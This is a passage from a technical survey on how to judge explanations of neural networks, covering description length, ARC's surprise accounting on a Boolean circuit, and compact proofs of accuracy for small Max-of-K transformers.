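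They also argue that unification is a standard for whole theories, and that research on neural networks does unify to some degree. For example, the design of the mammogram network also works for sorting ordinary photographs into more than 1,000 categories. This exposes a weakness in Prasetya's count, which treats the masses and positions of the planets as values to fill into Newton's patterns but treats the weights of a network as premises. If the weights are also values to fill in, then a short pattern of multiplying, adding and applying a nonlinear step covers every neural network. The number of patterns therefore depends on whether the weights count as values or as premises. Description length avoids this problem because it includes the weights either way.

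Páez calls the claim that opaque networks are scientifically explainable "either trivial or false". It is trivial if an explanation is just whatever causes or states produced the output, because every output has them. He argues that it is false if an explanation is a true text that someone can give. Erasmus and colleagues had already set aside the first meaning as irrelevant to what people want from AI, so the dispute is about the second.

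Some of Páez's objections are weak. He says that nobody can check which weights a network is using in its hidden layers, because many settings of the weights are about equally accurate. But even if the training data doesn't determine the weights, a researcher who has the network's files can read them. The objection does apply to outsiders when a company keeps its weights secret. Páez also says that the nonlinear steps make it hard to see how the inputs relate to the output. That is true, but it concerns understanding, which Erasmus and colleagues agree is harder when a network is complex.

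His objection about laws is stronger. Hempel held that a law must be general, and that a statement equivalent to a finite list of particular facts is not a law. Páez argues that a description of a trained network is such a list, since it gives one weight after another. The statistical explanation of the network's accuracy has a similar problem, because Erasmus and colleagues do not show how details of training could amount to a statistical law. Hempel also meant statistical explanation to apply to single events rather than rates of success. Páez objects to the two causal accounts on the grounds that a network passes along numbers, and that the real causal processes take place in the computer's hardware.

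These objections seriously weaken the claim that networks have explanations of the four traditional types. But they are unrelated to complexity, since they would apply equally to a network with three weights. The thesis therefore still holds as a conditional claim: if something is an explanation, making it longer does not by itself change that. This result is fairly weak for judging explanations, because even a complete list of the weights, which researchers already have, may qualify as one.

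Páez also quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who wrote that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, making the model itself unnecessary. This is too strong if it means that the explanation must be as large as the model. The 52-bit description of the ten-bit network gives every output correctly, while the network's weights take 3,200 bits. A faithful explanation must be as long as the model only if the model has no structure that allows a shorter one.

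### A pattern longer than the rules

In ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, Paul Christiano gives an example where the useful explanation is longer than the rules of the system. The system is the Game of Life, a simulation on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. Christiano estimates that these rules take perhaps 200 bits to write down. But the only explanation for a correlation in the simulation might be the behaviour of a particular pattern of 250 cells, which takes 250 bits to write down if it has no regularity.

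The number of bits needed to state the rules depends on the code. A code made for rules of this type needs only 18 bits, one for each combination of a cell's state and its number of live neighbours. A table that covers every arrangement of a cell and its neighbours takes 512 bits, which is longer than the pattern. Christiano argues that there is no limit to how much longer an explanation can be than the rules, so his point doesn't depend on the exact figures.

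The rules correspond to the weights of a network. Anyone who has the rules and the starting grid can compute everything that follows, so the 250-cell pattern does not shorten a description of the whole history. Even the correlation follows from the rules if the starting cells are assumed to be random. But deriving it directly would require averaging over every possible starting grid, and there are 2^400 of these for a grid of 20 by 20 cells. The pattern is valuable because it can replace this calculation with a much shorter one. That benefit counts under a standard of predictive power but not under one that measures only bits.

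Christiano also considers how hard an explanation is to find, as distinct from how large it is. He starts from the hope that explanations are no larger than the models they explain. GPT-3, for example, has 175 billion parameters. An explanation of that size would be far too large for a person to read, even if it explained only a simple behaviour, such as the correlation between the words "happy" and "smile". Still, there are 2^n strings of n bits, so an exhaustive search for an explanation of that size would take no longer than an exhaustive search for the model, provided candidates are equally easy to check. If a search instead improves the model through small changes, the same argument requires each change to the explanation to be no larger than the matching change to the model.

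The Game of Life shows that explanations are not always smaller than models, so Christiano needs another way to limit how much computation the search for an explanation takes. His example is a correlation caused by gliders, which are groups of five live cells that reappear one cell further along a diagonal every four steps. Gliders can cause a large correlation only if the simulation is big enough for them to appear often by chance. Someone who uses as much computation to search random cells as the model uses to simulate them will therefore find gliders about as quickly as they appear.

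A glider with a ring of dead cells around it fills a square of 25 cells. As a rough estimate, a random square of that size matches it with probability 2^−25, or about one in 34 million. Such matches are rare, but a large simulation contains many squares. For a pattern of 250 cells, the probability is 2^−250. Unless such a pattern could form from more common pieces, it would practically never appear, so it could not cause a noticeable correlation.

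Christiano conjectures that finding an explanation is never harder than finding and running the model. He calls this plausible and says that ARC has found no clear counterexamples but has no strong argument that the conjecture holds in the worst case. The gliders support the conjecture only for structures that appear by chance. Structures that come from long training might be much harder to find, which is presumably why he includes the difficulty of finding the model in the comparison.

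He expects that requiring an explanation humans can comprehend is significantly more demanding than requiring any explanation at all. ARC needs an explanation specific enough to separate different reasons for the same behaviour. If a network predicts that a smiling face will appear on camera, for example, the explanation must distinguish a prediction that depends on a person standing there from one that depends on someone tampering with the camera. Nobody has to be able to read the explanation, and ARC accepts explanations as large as the network itself. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do require explanations that humans can understand. They conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms that generalising networks learn, and they argue that mechanistic interpretability is intractable otherwise. If the conjecture is false, explanations of ARC's type could still exist.

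### Simplicity as one virtue among several

Ayonrinde and Jaburi take a pluralist position in *Evaluating Explanations*. They draw on four traditions to list "explanatory virtues", which they define as properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. These virtues are for choosing among valid explanations, which are those that concern the network itself, refer to real things inside it, give a step-by-step causal account and make testable predictions.

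The Bayesian virtues concern probability. Accuracy is the probability of the observed data given the explanation, and precision is high when an explanation rules out most of what might have happened. The explanation should also be probable in advance, given background theory. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add a virtue called co-explanation, which rewards an explanation for connecting observations. For data *x* made up of observations *x*ᵢ, it is

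log [ P(*x* | E) / ∏ P(*x*ᵢ | E) ].

Suppose E is the claim that two coins always land the same way up, with heads and tails equally likely. Under E, the probability of two heads is 1/2, while multiplying the separate probabilities gives 1/4. The ratio is 2, so E's score is one bit, the base-2 logarithm of that ratio. Their measure of unification averages this score over the data one might observe.

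This formula does not capture what Kitcher meant. Someone who has Newton's laws and all the masses and starting positions can predict each observation with certainty, so every probability is 1 and the score is zero. Yet Newton's mechanics is a standard example of unification. The rule "the first bit, with probability 1,000/1,024" also scores zero, because it treats the exceptions as independent.

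They take the criteria of accuracy, scope, consistency, simplicity and fruitfulness from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. Fruitfulness is the probability an explanation gives to data that nobody had when the explanation was made. They offer three measures of simplicity: the number of entities, the number of bits needed to describe the explanation given some background theory, and the length of the shortest program. These can disagree, since a theory might contain a single entity that takes many bits to describe. They say the right measure of simplicity for interpretability is still an open question.

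The physicist David Deutsch contributes the idea that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that people cannot easily adjust it to fit whatever they observe. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make this precise by requiring a local maximum of

log P(*x* | E) − *k*(E),

where *k* is a measure of complexity. A local maximum is a point from which no small edit raises the value. With the sign reversed, this is the two-part MDL sum, so an explanation is hard to vary in this sense if no small edit shortens the total description. Finally, the nomological virtue, which goes back to Hempel and Oppenheim, is to appeal to general laws or universal principles about neural networks. It has no formula.

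Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity, being hard to vary, and fruitfulness the most important virtues for choosing between valid explanations. Compression counts for a lot in this ranking because the formula for being hard to vary penalises complexity, as simplicity does. Fruitfulness represents prediction. None of their virtues measures how much computation a prediction takes, although when they discuss compact proofs they treat the amount of computation a proof requires as a measure of its simplicity.

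They acknowledge that the virtues can conflict and suggest looking for the best trade-off on a Pareto frontier, the set of options where improving one virtue means worsening another. For the ten-bit network, if accuracy is the share of correct outputs, the frontier contains the four-bit rule at 97.7% and the 52-bit description at 100%. It excludes the full table and the rule with 24 listed exceptions because both are longer than the 52-bit description and no more accurate. The frontier does not determine which of the two remaining options is better.

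Hard-to-varyness does not decide between the rule and the longer description either. The total description length is about 168 bits with the rule and 52 with the longer description, so the longer one is better by MDL. But a hard-to-vary explanation only has to be a local maximum, which means that small edits make it worse. Adding one exception to the rule takes ten bits and saves about five, so the rule may well be a local maximum too. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count usefulness for a particular task as a form of fruitfulness, which would decide between the two if everyone had the same task. But the four-bit rule is enough for estimating the network's average output, while anyone who needs every output has to use the longer description.

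## A Boolean circuit explained in bits

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's list of virtues includes no way to weigh an explanation's length against its accuracy. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* measures both in bits, so they can be weighed directly. The method is meant for explanations that give a best guess when a proof is infeasible.

### Best guesses without proofs

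Nobody has proved that a tenth of the decimal digits of π are 0s. A proof would have to rule out every pattern that might make 0s more or less common. But as long as nobody has pointed out such a pattern, we can reasonably treat the digits as uniformly random and expect a tenth of them to be 0s. ARC calls this kind of argument a heuristic explanation. In such an argument, we assume no structure beyond what someone has pointed out, and we may revise the conclusion when someone points out more.

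Most of these guesses rest on the presumption of independence, which Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, take from existing practice in number theory. If we have estimates for the probabilities of A and B but know nothing about how the two are related, we guess that

P(A and B) ≈ P(A) × P(B).

For example, a random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. The rule therefore predicts about N/(ln N)² cases below N in which *x* and *x* + 2 are both prime. It predicts just as many in which *x* and *x* + 1 are both prime, which is badly wrong because one of two neighbouring numbers is always even. Correcting for this cuts the second estimate to almost zero. It also raises the first, since *x* + 2 is odd whenever *x* is an odd prime, and odd numbers are twice as likely to be prime as numbers in general. All the known corrections together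 leave the first estimate about 30% above its original value.

A later example from ARC concerns the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101 to 120. Before any of these digits are calculated, the best guess for their sum is 20 × 4.5 = 90. If someone then shows that the digit for 101 is a 5, the guess becomes 90.5, because the other nineteen digits still count as 4.5 each.

A correct argument can also make a guess worse. Christiano and colleagues consider three numbers that are each +1 or −1, so the first guess for their sum is 0. A proof that the first number is +1 raises the guess to 1. If the other two are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the new guess is further off than the first. Accuracy on a single question is therefore an unreliable way to grade an argument.

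In a circuit, the presumption of independence fails when two parts share an input. Christiano and colleagues give a small example with three inputs, in which two gates feed a final gate that outputs 1 when they disagree. If each gate outputs 1 with probability 3/8, independently of the other, they disagree 47% of the time. They actually disagree 25% of the time, because they share an input and so agree more often than independent gates would. Christiano and colleagues knew of no general procedure for making all such corrections consistently, and finding one was their main open problem.

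### Surprise as a common unit

An event with probability *p* has a surprise of log₂(1/*p*) bits, so a fair coin that lands heads has a surprise of one bit. ARC's surprise accounting scores an explanation by the sum

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The first term counts the coincidences in the explanation, meaning the facts that happen to be true. The second measures how unlikely the phenomenon remains given the explanation. A lower total is better. ARC compares the two terms to the length of a proof and the tightness of its bound, though length and tightness have no common unit.

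Christiano and colleagues had sketched the idea in 2022 to explain what is wrong with proof by brute force. If a circuit always outputs 1, checking every input leaves each case looking like a coincidence, so the proof is as surprising as the fact it was supposed to explain. They considered measuring an argument's surprise by its length but found this too crude, because some steps are more surprising than others.

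### Four explanations of one circuit

ARC's worked example is a circuit with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both its inputs are TRUE, an OR gate if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its single input. The top half of the circuit has seven AND and OR gates, in layers of four, two and one. The bottom half has the same shape and uses the same eight inputs, and a final gate combines the two halves. NOT gates sit on some of the wires, seemingly at random, yet the circuit outputs TRUE for every combination of inputs.

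The circuit outputs TRUE on all 2^8 = 256 inputs. With no explanation, each output is as surprising as the result of a fair coin toss, which is 1 bit. The total is 0 bits for the explanation plus 256 bits for the outputs.

The final gate is an OR gate. Specifying this takes one bit, because it could equally have been an AND gate. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so each output now has a surprise of log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits. The total is 1 + 256 log₂(1/0.75), or about 107.25 bits.

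The third explanation adds a pattern in the NOT gates. Each wire into a gate in the top half is paired with a wire in the bottom half, and the two wires into the final gate form another pair, for a total of 15. In the eight pairs that come directly from the inputs, exactly one wire has a NOT gate. In the other seven, either both wires have one or neither does. The pattern takes 15 bits to describe, because each pair needs one bit to record whether its two wires match.

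In the first layer, partner wires always carry opposite values, a correlation of −1. This explanation doesn't specify the gates' types, so two partner gates are both OR gates with probability 1/4. Only then can they both output TRUE on opposite inputs, and they do so half the time. They therefore both output TRUE with probability 1/8, compared with 1/4 for independent gates, which gives a correlation of −0.5. Each further layer halves the correlation, to −0.25 and then to −0.125 at the final gate. The chance that the final gate outputs TRUE rises only from 0.75 to 0.78125, and the total is 16 + 256 log₂(1/0.78125), or about 107.17 bits. Describing the pattern takes 15 bits and saves 15.08 bits.

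The last explanation adds that wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. This takes seven more bits, one for each pair of gates. By De Morgan's laws, NOT (A AND B) is the same as (NOT A) OR (NOT B), and NOT (A OR B) is the same as (NOT A) AND (NOT B). Paired gates with opposite inputs therefore have opposite outputs. The matching NOT gates on the later wires keep the values opposite, so the correlation stays at −1 through every layer. The final OR gate therefore receives one TRUE and one FALSE input, and always outputs TRUE. The total is 23 + 0 bits.

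| What someone has noticed | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise left | Total | Estimated share of TRUE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 | 50% |
| Final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 | 75% |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 | 78.1% |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 | 100% |

The pattern of AND and OR gates would be useless without the pattern of NOT gates. If the NOT gates were random, partner wires would be as likely to agree as to disagree, and the two halves would look independent. Someone who noticed only the final gate and the seven opposite pairs would need 8 + 106.25 = 114.25 bits, which is worse than the final gate alone. A search that kept only findings that immediately reduced the total might therefore never reach the 23-bit explanation.

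The last explanation is a proof, but a heuristic explanation can be complete without being one. SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles its input into 256 output bits. By treating every intermediate value as random, Christiano and colleagues estimate a chance of 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, that at least one 256-bit input gives all zeros. ARC would not expect anyone to do better than this kind of guess for a circuit that implements such a function.

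### When to stop looking

ARC proposes comparing the total surprise with the amount of optimization that produced the phenomenon. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. Jacob Hilton, who wrote ARC's post, built the circuit by choosing the top half at random, copying it, reversing the copy by De Morgan's laws and joining the halves with an OR gate. For a random circuit to have this structure, 23 binary choices would have to come out right: seven gates and 14 places for a NOT gate in the bottom half, the type of the final gate, and whether the two wires into it match. Choosing one circuit in 2^23 can produce a coincidence of about 23 bits, but is very unlikely to produce one of 107 bits. Someone who knew this and had only the third explanation could therefore tell that it was missing something.

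The match isn't quite as exact as it looks. The last gates of the two halves feed directly into the final OR gate, and the full explanation uses one bit to specify that one of them is an AND and the other an OR. Two OR gates would have worked as well, so the explanation only needs to specify that at least one is an OR. This is true of three in four random pairs, so it takes only 0.415 bits. The other six pairs allow the same saving, with AND in place of OR wherever an odd number of NOT gates lies between the pair and the final gate. The total falls to 16 + 7 × 0.415, or about 18.9 bits, and the output is still certain. Hilton allowed that his construction might be accidentally redundant, and in this sense it was, because it contains more regularity than the output requires. The comparison works only if the optimization is measured by what the phenomenon needed, which would be much harder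 to determine for a trained network.

This criterion also answers the old question of whether a lookup table can explain a network that memorises facts. ARC's answer is that the table is good enough if no other explanation has a lower total surprise. Suppose a network has memorised the birthdays of 1,000 people. Each date takes about 8.5 bits, so the table takes about 8,500, as much as the surprise of getting every date right by luck. If the dates follow no pattern, no explanation can do better. A brute-force table for the circuit is also no better than having no explanation, but it is a poor explanation because a 23-bit one exists. If a network generalises, an explanation based on how it generalises may likewise have a lower total surprise than the table.

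In practice, nobody can check every input of a large network, so it's unclear which phenomenon to explain. Hilton suggested starting from a claim that random samples support, such as that the circuit outputs TRUE on at least 99% of inputs. He thought the 23-bit explanation was probably still the best one for this weaker claim, and that explanation also shows that the circuit outputs TRUE on every input. In this case, looking for the lowest total would lead from a statistical regularity to a guarantee.

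### The choice of reference class

The final OR gate takes one bit to specify because the only alternative was AND. Hilton conceded that this choice of alternatives was somewhat arbitrary. His bit counts assume a reference class, the set of alternatives an explanation is measured against. Here it consists of circuits in which each two-input gate is randomly an AND or an OR, and each wire into such a gate randomly does or doesn't have a NOT gate. The counts depend on the vocabulary, as Goodman's measure of simplicity does.

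A wider class shows how much. A two-input gate has four possible combinations of inputs and can output TRUE or FALSE on each, so there are 2^4 = 16 kinds of gate. Suppose a random circuit draws each gate from all sixteen, and the cost of a fact is again the number of bits by which it narrows the random choice. Separate NOT gates are now unnecessary, because the sixteen kinds include AND and OR with either input reversed. Fixing the final gate costs log₂ 16 = 4 bits. Each of the seven gates in the bottom half must be the one kind that reverses its partner, which costs another 4 bits each. The total is 4 + 28 = 32 bits. If the wires can also have NOT gates, the 15 pairs of wires bring it to 47. (This recount is this reference's arithmetic, not ARC's.)

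The full explanation's total surprise remains far below the 256 bits of no explanation in all three classes. The match with optimization also holds if both sides use the same class, since a random circuit fits the pattern with probability 2^−32 in the second class and 2^−47 in the third. But the third explanation beat the second by less than a tenth of a bit, and a different class could easily reverse that. Large differences in total surprise are therefore more reliable than small ones, as with description lengths.

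Hilton called the arbitrary choice of class an obstacle to formalizing surprise accounting, and said the core issue was unresolved. He wanted to allow explanations that combine several classes, and perhaps some "subjective" ones that correspond to no precise set of probabilities. In 2025 ARC turned to the more concrete goal of outperforming random sampling. Researchers have also tried surprise accounting on small trained networks.

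### How it differs from minimum description length

Surprise accounting resembles MDL, since both add the bits in an explanation to the bits it leaves unexplained. Hilton agreed that the basic idea is the same but said the two methods solve different problems. MDL selects a model for a given set of data. If the data are the circuit's 256 inputs, each paired with the output TRUE, MDL would select a much simpler circuit that always outputs TRUE. If the model must consist of gates, "the first input OR its opposite" would do. A heuristic explanation has to show why the given circuit behaves as it does, and the simpler circuit doesn't show this, although it predicts every output correctly.

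One could reply that MDL should be applied to the circuit's wiring instead of its outputs. The wiring involves 45 binary choices, 15 for the gates and 30 for the NOT gates. The pattern behind the fourth explanation makes 23 of them predictable from the rest, so it shortens the description of the wiring from 45 bits to 22, not counting the bits needed to state the pattern. Surprise accounting counts the same 23 bits against the explanation, because explaining the output this way requires assuming an unlikely coincidence in the wiring.

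The two aims can therefore favour different findings. Suppose every gate in the top half had happened to be an AND gate. Noticing this would save up to seven more bits in a description of the wiring, but it would not improve the explanation of why the circuit always outputs TRUE, because the argument from De Morgan's laws works for any top half.

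## A small transformer explained by proofs of its accuracy

ARC's 23-bit explanation of the Boolean circuit was also a proof, because the circuit followed its pattern exactly. A trained network follows a pattern only approximately, so a guarantee requires bounding the deviations. Gross and colleagues tried this on small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers. ARC supported the project, although it doubts that proofs can ever work for large networks.

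### The task and the networks

Each input is a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, and the right output is the largest of them. The researchers call this task Max-of-K, here with K = 4. There are 64^4 possible lists, or about 16.8 million. The researchers trained 151 networks that differed only in their random seeds, each on 384,000 random lists, less than 2.5% of the total. On average, the trained networks are right on 99.92% of all lists and wrong on about 13,000.

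A transformer is the type of network behind today's language models. These transformers have one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 weights, and they lack the blocks of nonlinear neurons (MLPs) that language models contain. The network turns each number into a vector with 32 entries. The attention head gives each of the four positions a share of attention and averages information from them in those proportions. The network uses the result to compute a score for each of the 64 possible answers and outputs the answer with the highest score. The last number in the list also affects the scores without going through the attention head.

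Gross and colleagues found that larger numbers get more attention, and that the head copies the numbers that get attention into the output. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, almost regardless of which number comes last in the list. In a table with a row for each attended number and a column for each answer, the entry where the two match is on average about 22 points above the others in its row. Copying is unreliable only for numbers up to about 6, and only 2,401 lists contain no larger number.

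These averages show roughly how the network works. In the list 50, 49, 10, 3, the 50 gets about 77% of the attention and the 49 about 23%, so the answer 50 leads by about 12 points. In the list 50, 49, 49, 49, the 50 gets only 53%, and its lead shrinks to about 1.5 points. The direct effects of the last number are typically about 2.5 points, so they could change the answer for the second list.

### What a proof consists of

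Each proof establishes that a particular network's accuracy is at least *b*. It uses a program that computes a number from a network's weights. A mathematical argument shows that, for any weights, this number is at most the network's true accuracy. Running the program on the particular network gives *b*, and the record of the run completes the proof.

This record is much longer than the argument, so Gross and colleagues measure the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations in the run. Tightness is again *b*/*s*, with the true accuracy as *s*. The time people spend studying the network doesn't count, as Gross explained in an interview with Filan (2025), *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*. A compact proof is quick to check but may be very hard to find. (The argument is about exact numbers, while computers round. The researchers left the proof that rounding does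 no harm to future work.)

Researchers often test an interpretation by ablation. They replace the parts of the network that it leaves out with zeros, averages or values from other inputs, and check whether the network still works. For instance, removing the effect of position on attention left the average accuracy at 99.93%. A proof has to use pessimal ablation, which replaces the unexplained parts with whatever values do the most damage. In the list 50, 49, 49, 49, the 50 keeps its lead of 1.5 points if we set the direct effect to zero. But if we can prove only that the direct effect is no larger than 2.5 points, we have to count this list as a possible error.

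### From 2^47 operations to 2^21

The brute-force proof runs the network on all 16.8 million lists. It takes about 2^47 operations and gives the exact accuracy, 99.92% on average.

A much shorter proof uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average, which can never be more extreme than the things it averages. To show that the network gets the list 50, 20, 10, 3 right, the researchers only need to check simpler lists that contain 50, end in 3, and fill the other places with 50s, 3s or copies of just one other number from the list. They also assume the most harmful order, since order hardly affects the network. This leaves only combinations of three numbers to consider, so they call it the cubic proof. They compute the tables that describe the network's parts once and reuse them for every combination.

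The cubic proof takes about 34 million (2^25) operations, four million times fewer than brute force. It proves an accuracy of at least 95.3%. The true error rate is 0.08%, so the proof allows for almost 60 times as many errors as the network makes. Gross told Filan that this step requires surprisingly little insight. It is enough to know that the network gets the right answer by attending to a single number, and to treat everything else as an error term.

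The saving in computation grows quickly with the length of the list. For lists of twenty numbers, Gross and colleagues estimate that brute force would take 2^148 operations, about 2^70 times the computation used to train GPT-3. (Gross's comparison on AXRP with the training of GPT-4 was therefore far too low.) Their cubic proof takes about 2^29 operations, runs in under two minutes and proves an average accuracy of 88.4%. This is the clearest practical success of the method, because nobody could get a useful guarantee for these networks by checking lists one at a time.

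A still shorter proof has to avoid checking every combination of three numbers. Numbers far below the largest get hardly any attention, so the researchers group them and assume the most harmful effect that any member of the group has on the scores. If the network would still be right, they count every list in the group as correct, and otherwise they count every list in it as wrong. They also work out some effects separately and add up the worst cases.

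Adding up worst cases can be very wasteful. Suppose the right answer's lead over another answer is *f*(*x*, *y*) + *g*(*y*, *z*), where *x*, *y* and *z* describe the list. If we can afford to go through pairs but not triples, the simplest bound is

min [*f*(*x*, *y*) + *g*(*y*, *z*)] ≥ min *f*(*x*, *y*) + min *g*(*y*, *z*).

But the two minima on the right may occur at different values of *y*, and a single list has only one. Suppose *f* is 0 when *y* = 1 and 10 when *y* = 2. Suppose *g* averages 10 when *y* = 1 and 0 when *y* = 2, and varies by up to 1 in either direction with *z*. The lead is then at least 9, but the simple bound is 0 − 1 = −1, so we would have to count the list as a possible error.

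The "mean+diff" trick moves the average of *g* over *z* into the first term. That term is now 10 for both values of *y*, and the remainder of *g* is at least −1, so the bound is 9. The trick helps when *g* varies a lot with *y* but little with *z*, and the researchers knew from their interpretation which parts of the network behave this way. The trick raised the proven accuracy of the sub-cubic proof from 34.9% to 70.2%, with about the same number of operations.

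| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brute force | 2^47 | 99.92% | 2^30 |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 95.3% | 2^14 |
| Sub-cubic with mean+diff | 2^21 | 70.2% | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic without mean+diff | 2^21 | 34.9% | 2^13 |

### Whether understanding improves the proofs

The last column of the table measures how much a proof leaves unexplained. Gross and colleagues define unexplained dimensionality as the number of free parameters needed to describe the network's behaviour fully, if the structure the proof assumes is really there. Brute force assumes no structure, so it treats the network as a list of 64 scores for each of 2^24 inputs, or 2^30 numbers in total. The cubic proof treats the network as five tables containing 12,800 numbers in total, or roughly 2^14.

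Across the 102 kinds of proof they tried, 100 of them sub-cubic, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained, which they take as evidence that shorter proofs require more understanding. This evidence is suggestive at best, because both quantities depend on how many cases the proof handles separately, so the two would probably be correlated anyway. The relationship also weakens among the shortest proofs. One of them describes the attention scores by a single main direction of variation and leaves only 2^12 dimensions unexplained, but it takes about 2^22 operations, slightly more than the ordinary sub-cubic proof, and its advantage would appear only in larger networks.

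The places where the researchers got stuck are more convincing. They couldn't find a computationally efficient way to bound the table that describes copying, and they didn't understand how the network fits copying between 64 numbers into vectors with only 32 entries. Conversely, they learned that the direct effects of the possible last numbers hardly depend on which number is last, because replacing these effects with their average didn't weaken the bound much. But they acknowledge that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights about the network.

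They also tested whether a more faithful interpretation gives a tighter bound when proof length stays the same. Some of their proofs replace the table of attention scores with a rank-one table, in which every row is a multiple of the same row. The real table is the sum of one very large rank-one table and several small ones. The sizes of these tables are called singular values, and the largest is on average about 620 times the next. This ratio varies between the 151 networks, and the rank-one interpretation is more faithful when the ratio is higher.

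Higher ratios did go with tighter bounds. For the kind of proof with the clearest trend, the fitted line was

*b*/*s* = 0.00020 × ratio + 0.44, with *R*² = 0.41.

The ratio accounts for about 41% of the variation in tightness. An increase of one standard deviation (130) in the ratio goes with an increase of only about 0.026 in tightness. For longer lists or a larger range of numbers, *R*² was between 0.22 and 0.42. Some relationship is expected because the proof must allow for whatever the rank-one table leaves out. The relationship still supports the claim that proofs can detect unfaithfulness, at least for this one feature of these networks.

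When the researchers compared all the proofs together, those that used more understanding of the network tended to give looser bounds. They explain this as an instance of Simpson's paradox, where a trend within each group reverses once the groups are combined. Within a group of similar proofs, a more faithful interpretation gives a tighter bound. But proofs that use more of the interpretation are usually shorter, and a shorter proof discards more detail about the network, which loosens the bound. Anyone judging an interpretation by the tightness of its bound therefore has to consider the length of the proof too.

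### How small errors compound

The table of attention scores is the product of four matrices. For this network, multiplying them is easy and shows that the product is close to rank one. But the researchers wanted proofs whose length grows only in proportion to the number of weights, and multiplying the matrices takes too many operations for that. They had to approximate each matrix separately and then bound the combined effect of the errors.

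To see what goes wrong in a simplified case, suppose every entry in the leftover part of each matrix is either +*e* or −*e*, in no particular pattern. Each entry in the product of the four leftovers is then a sum of 32^3 = 32,768 terms, because the product sums over three shared dimensions of size 32. Each term is +*e*^4 or −*e*^4. If the signs are random, most terms cancel and the sum is typically about 181*e*^4 in size, where 181 is roughly the square root of 32,768. In the worst case, all the signs agree and the sum is 32,768*e*^4, about 181 times larger.

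Gross and colleagues found the same problem in the real matrices, where the worst-case bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. A difference of about 1.2 in the attention score is enough to separate two neighbouring numbers. If the error bound is much larger than this, a proof cannot rule out that the wrong number gets most of the attention. Their simplest bound on the leftovers made the guarantee worthless. Even with better tricks, proofs that avoided multiplying the attention matrices guaranteed an accuracy of only about 32%.

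The network doesn't actually suffer from these errors. Gross recalled that replacing the attention table with its rank-one part may even improve accuracy. But it is hard to prove that the leftovers do no harm without computing their product, and the researchers suspect that there is often no short explanation that humans could understand. Gross compared the problem to explaining how a person grows. A biologist can describe the processes of growth, but to prove that a person will grow, they would also have to show that nothing in the body acts like any of the poisons that could kill that person.

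### The dispute over scaling

ARC concluded that provable guarantees are unworkable as a long-term goal for large networks because proof is too strict a standard. A proof has to account for every way parts of the network might interact, including ways unrelated to the behaviour in question. Even when no harmful interaction exists, its absence is hard to prove, just as it is hard to prove that the digits of π contain no pattern.

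In ARC's example, one neuron in an image network detects curves and passes this information to another curve detector in a later layer. Any guarantee about the later neuron would require a proof that no other neuron cancels the signal from the earlier one. Interpretability researchers normally assume no such neuron exists unless somebody has found one. A heuristic explanation makes this kind of assumption explicitly.

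While visiting ARC, Wu developed a heuristic estimate of the same model's accuracy (*max of k Heuristic Estimator*, 2024). According to ARC, the estimate roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them, and it comes much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs do. Running the network on 100 random lists would usually also come closer than the proofs, so the estimate is interesting mainly because Wu derived it from the network's structure.

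Wu also estimated a different quantity, "soft accuracy", which is the average probability that the network gives to the right answer, and considered only lists of four different numbers, about 91% of all lists. A network that always gave the right answer a probability of 51% would have an ordinary accuracy of 100% but a soft accuracy of 51%. ARC has since made mechanistic estimates central to its research and hopes to improve them by using structure found during training.

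Gross and colleagues, who defend proofs, agree with much of this. They call scaling an open question and suggest that heuristic guarantees for typical cases might replace worst-case ones. They present compact proofs mainly as a way to measure understanding, and argue that whatever makes a proof difficult is usually something people don't understand about the network. But the compounding errors don't fit this argument well, because there may be nothing more to understand about a leftover with no structure.

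In the interview with Filan, Gross said he had found no fundamental obstacle to scaling, as long as people are willing to change the network. They could train it further to suppress noise that does nothing. Other noise comes from parts of the network that are useful elsewhere, so they can't simply remove it. For example, large networks store many features as vectors that are nearly at right angles, and proving this for random vectors means checking every pair. If the vectors were chosen by a systematic rule, the proof could take much less computation. Gross thought such changes might be worthwhile where the stakes are extremely high. For models as companies deploy them now, he didn't expect any compact proof to do much more than run the model and merge a few nearly identical inputs.

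Filan also asked what one would want to prove about a large model, since a good bound on average performance does little to rule out rare catastrophes. Gross answered that because these proofs divide the inputs into cases, one can give more weight to dangerous cases, though the bound may become much worse. He thought even a weak claim would be useful, such as that another model classifies every output as safe. A short enough proof of that claim could reveal which parts of the network matter for safety in general. This relies on the hypothesis that compression goes with generalisation, which the Max-of-K experiments don't test for safety.

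Gross and others have tried to extend the method to language models using crosscoders, which are trained to describe the activity in all of a network's layers as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. If the features didn't interact, one could run each feature through the network separately instead of every input. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how such a proof could work in principle, with an error term for features that meet at the same neuron. Gross had expected the full guarantee to be vacuous unless there were nearly as many features as inputs, but he hoped the error terms would at least show where features interact and where researchers need to look more closely.

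Guarantees also exist for larger models, but they cover less. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes certificates for attention mechanisms inside pretrained transformers. Each certificate holds only for small changes around a given input, whereas the Max-of-K proofs cover every possible input to a tiny network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call compact proofs a gold standard for evaluating explanations, but they say nobody yet knows how to get informative bounds for much larger models.

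### What a shorter proof compresses

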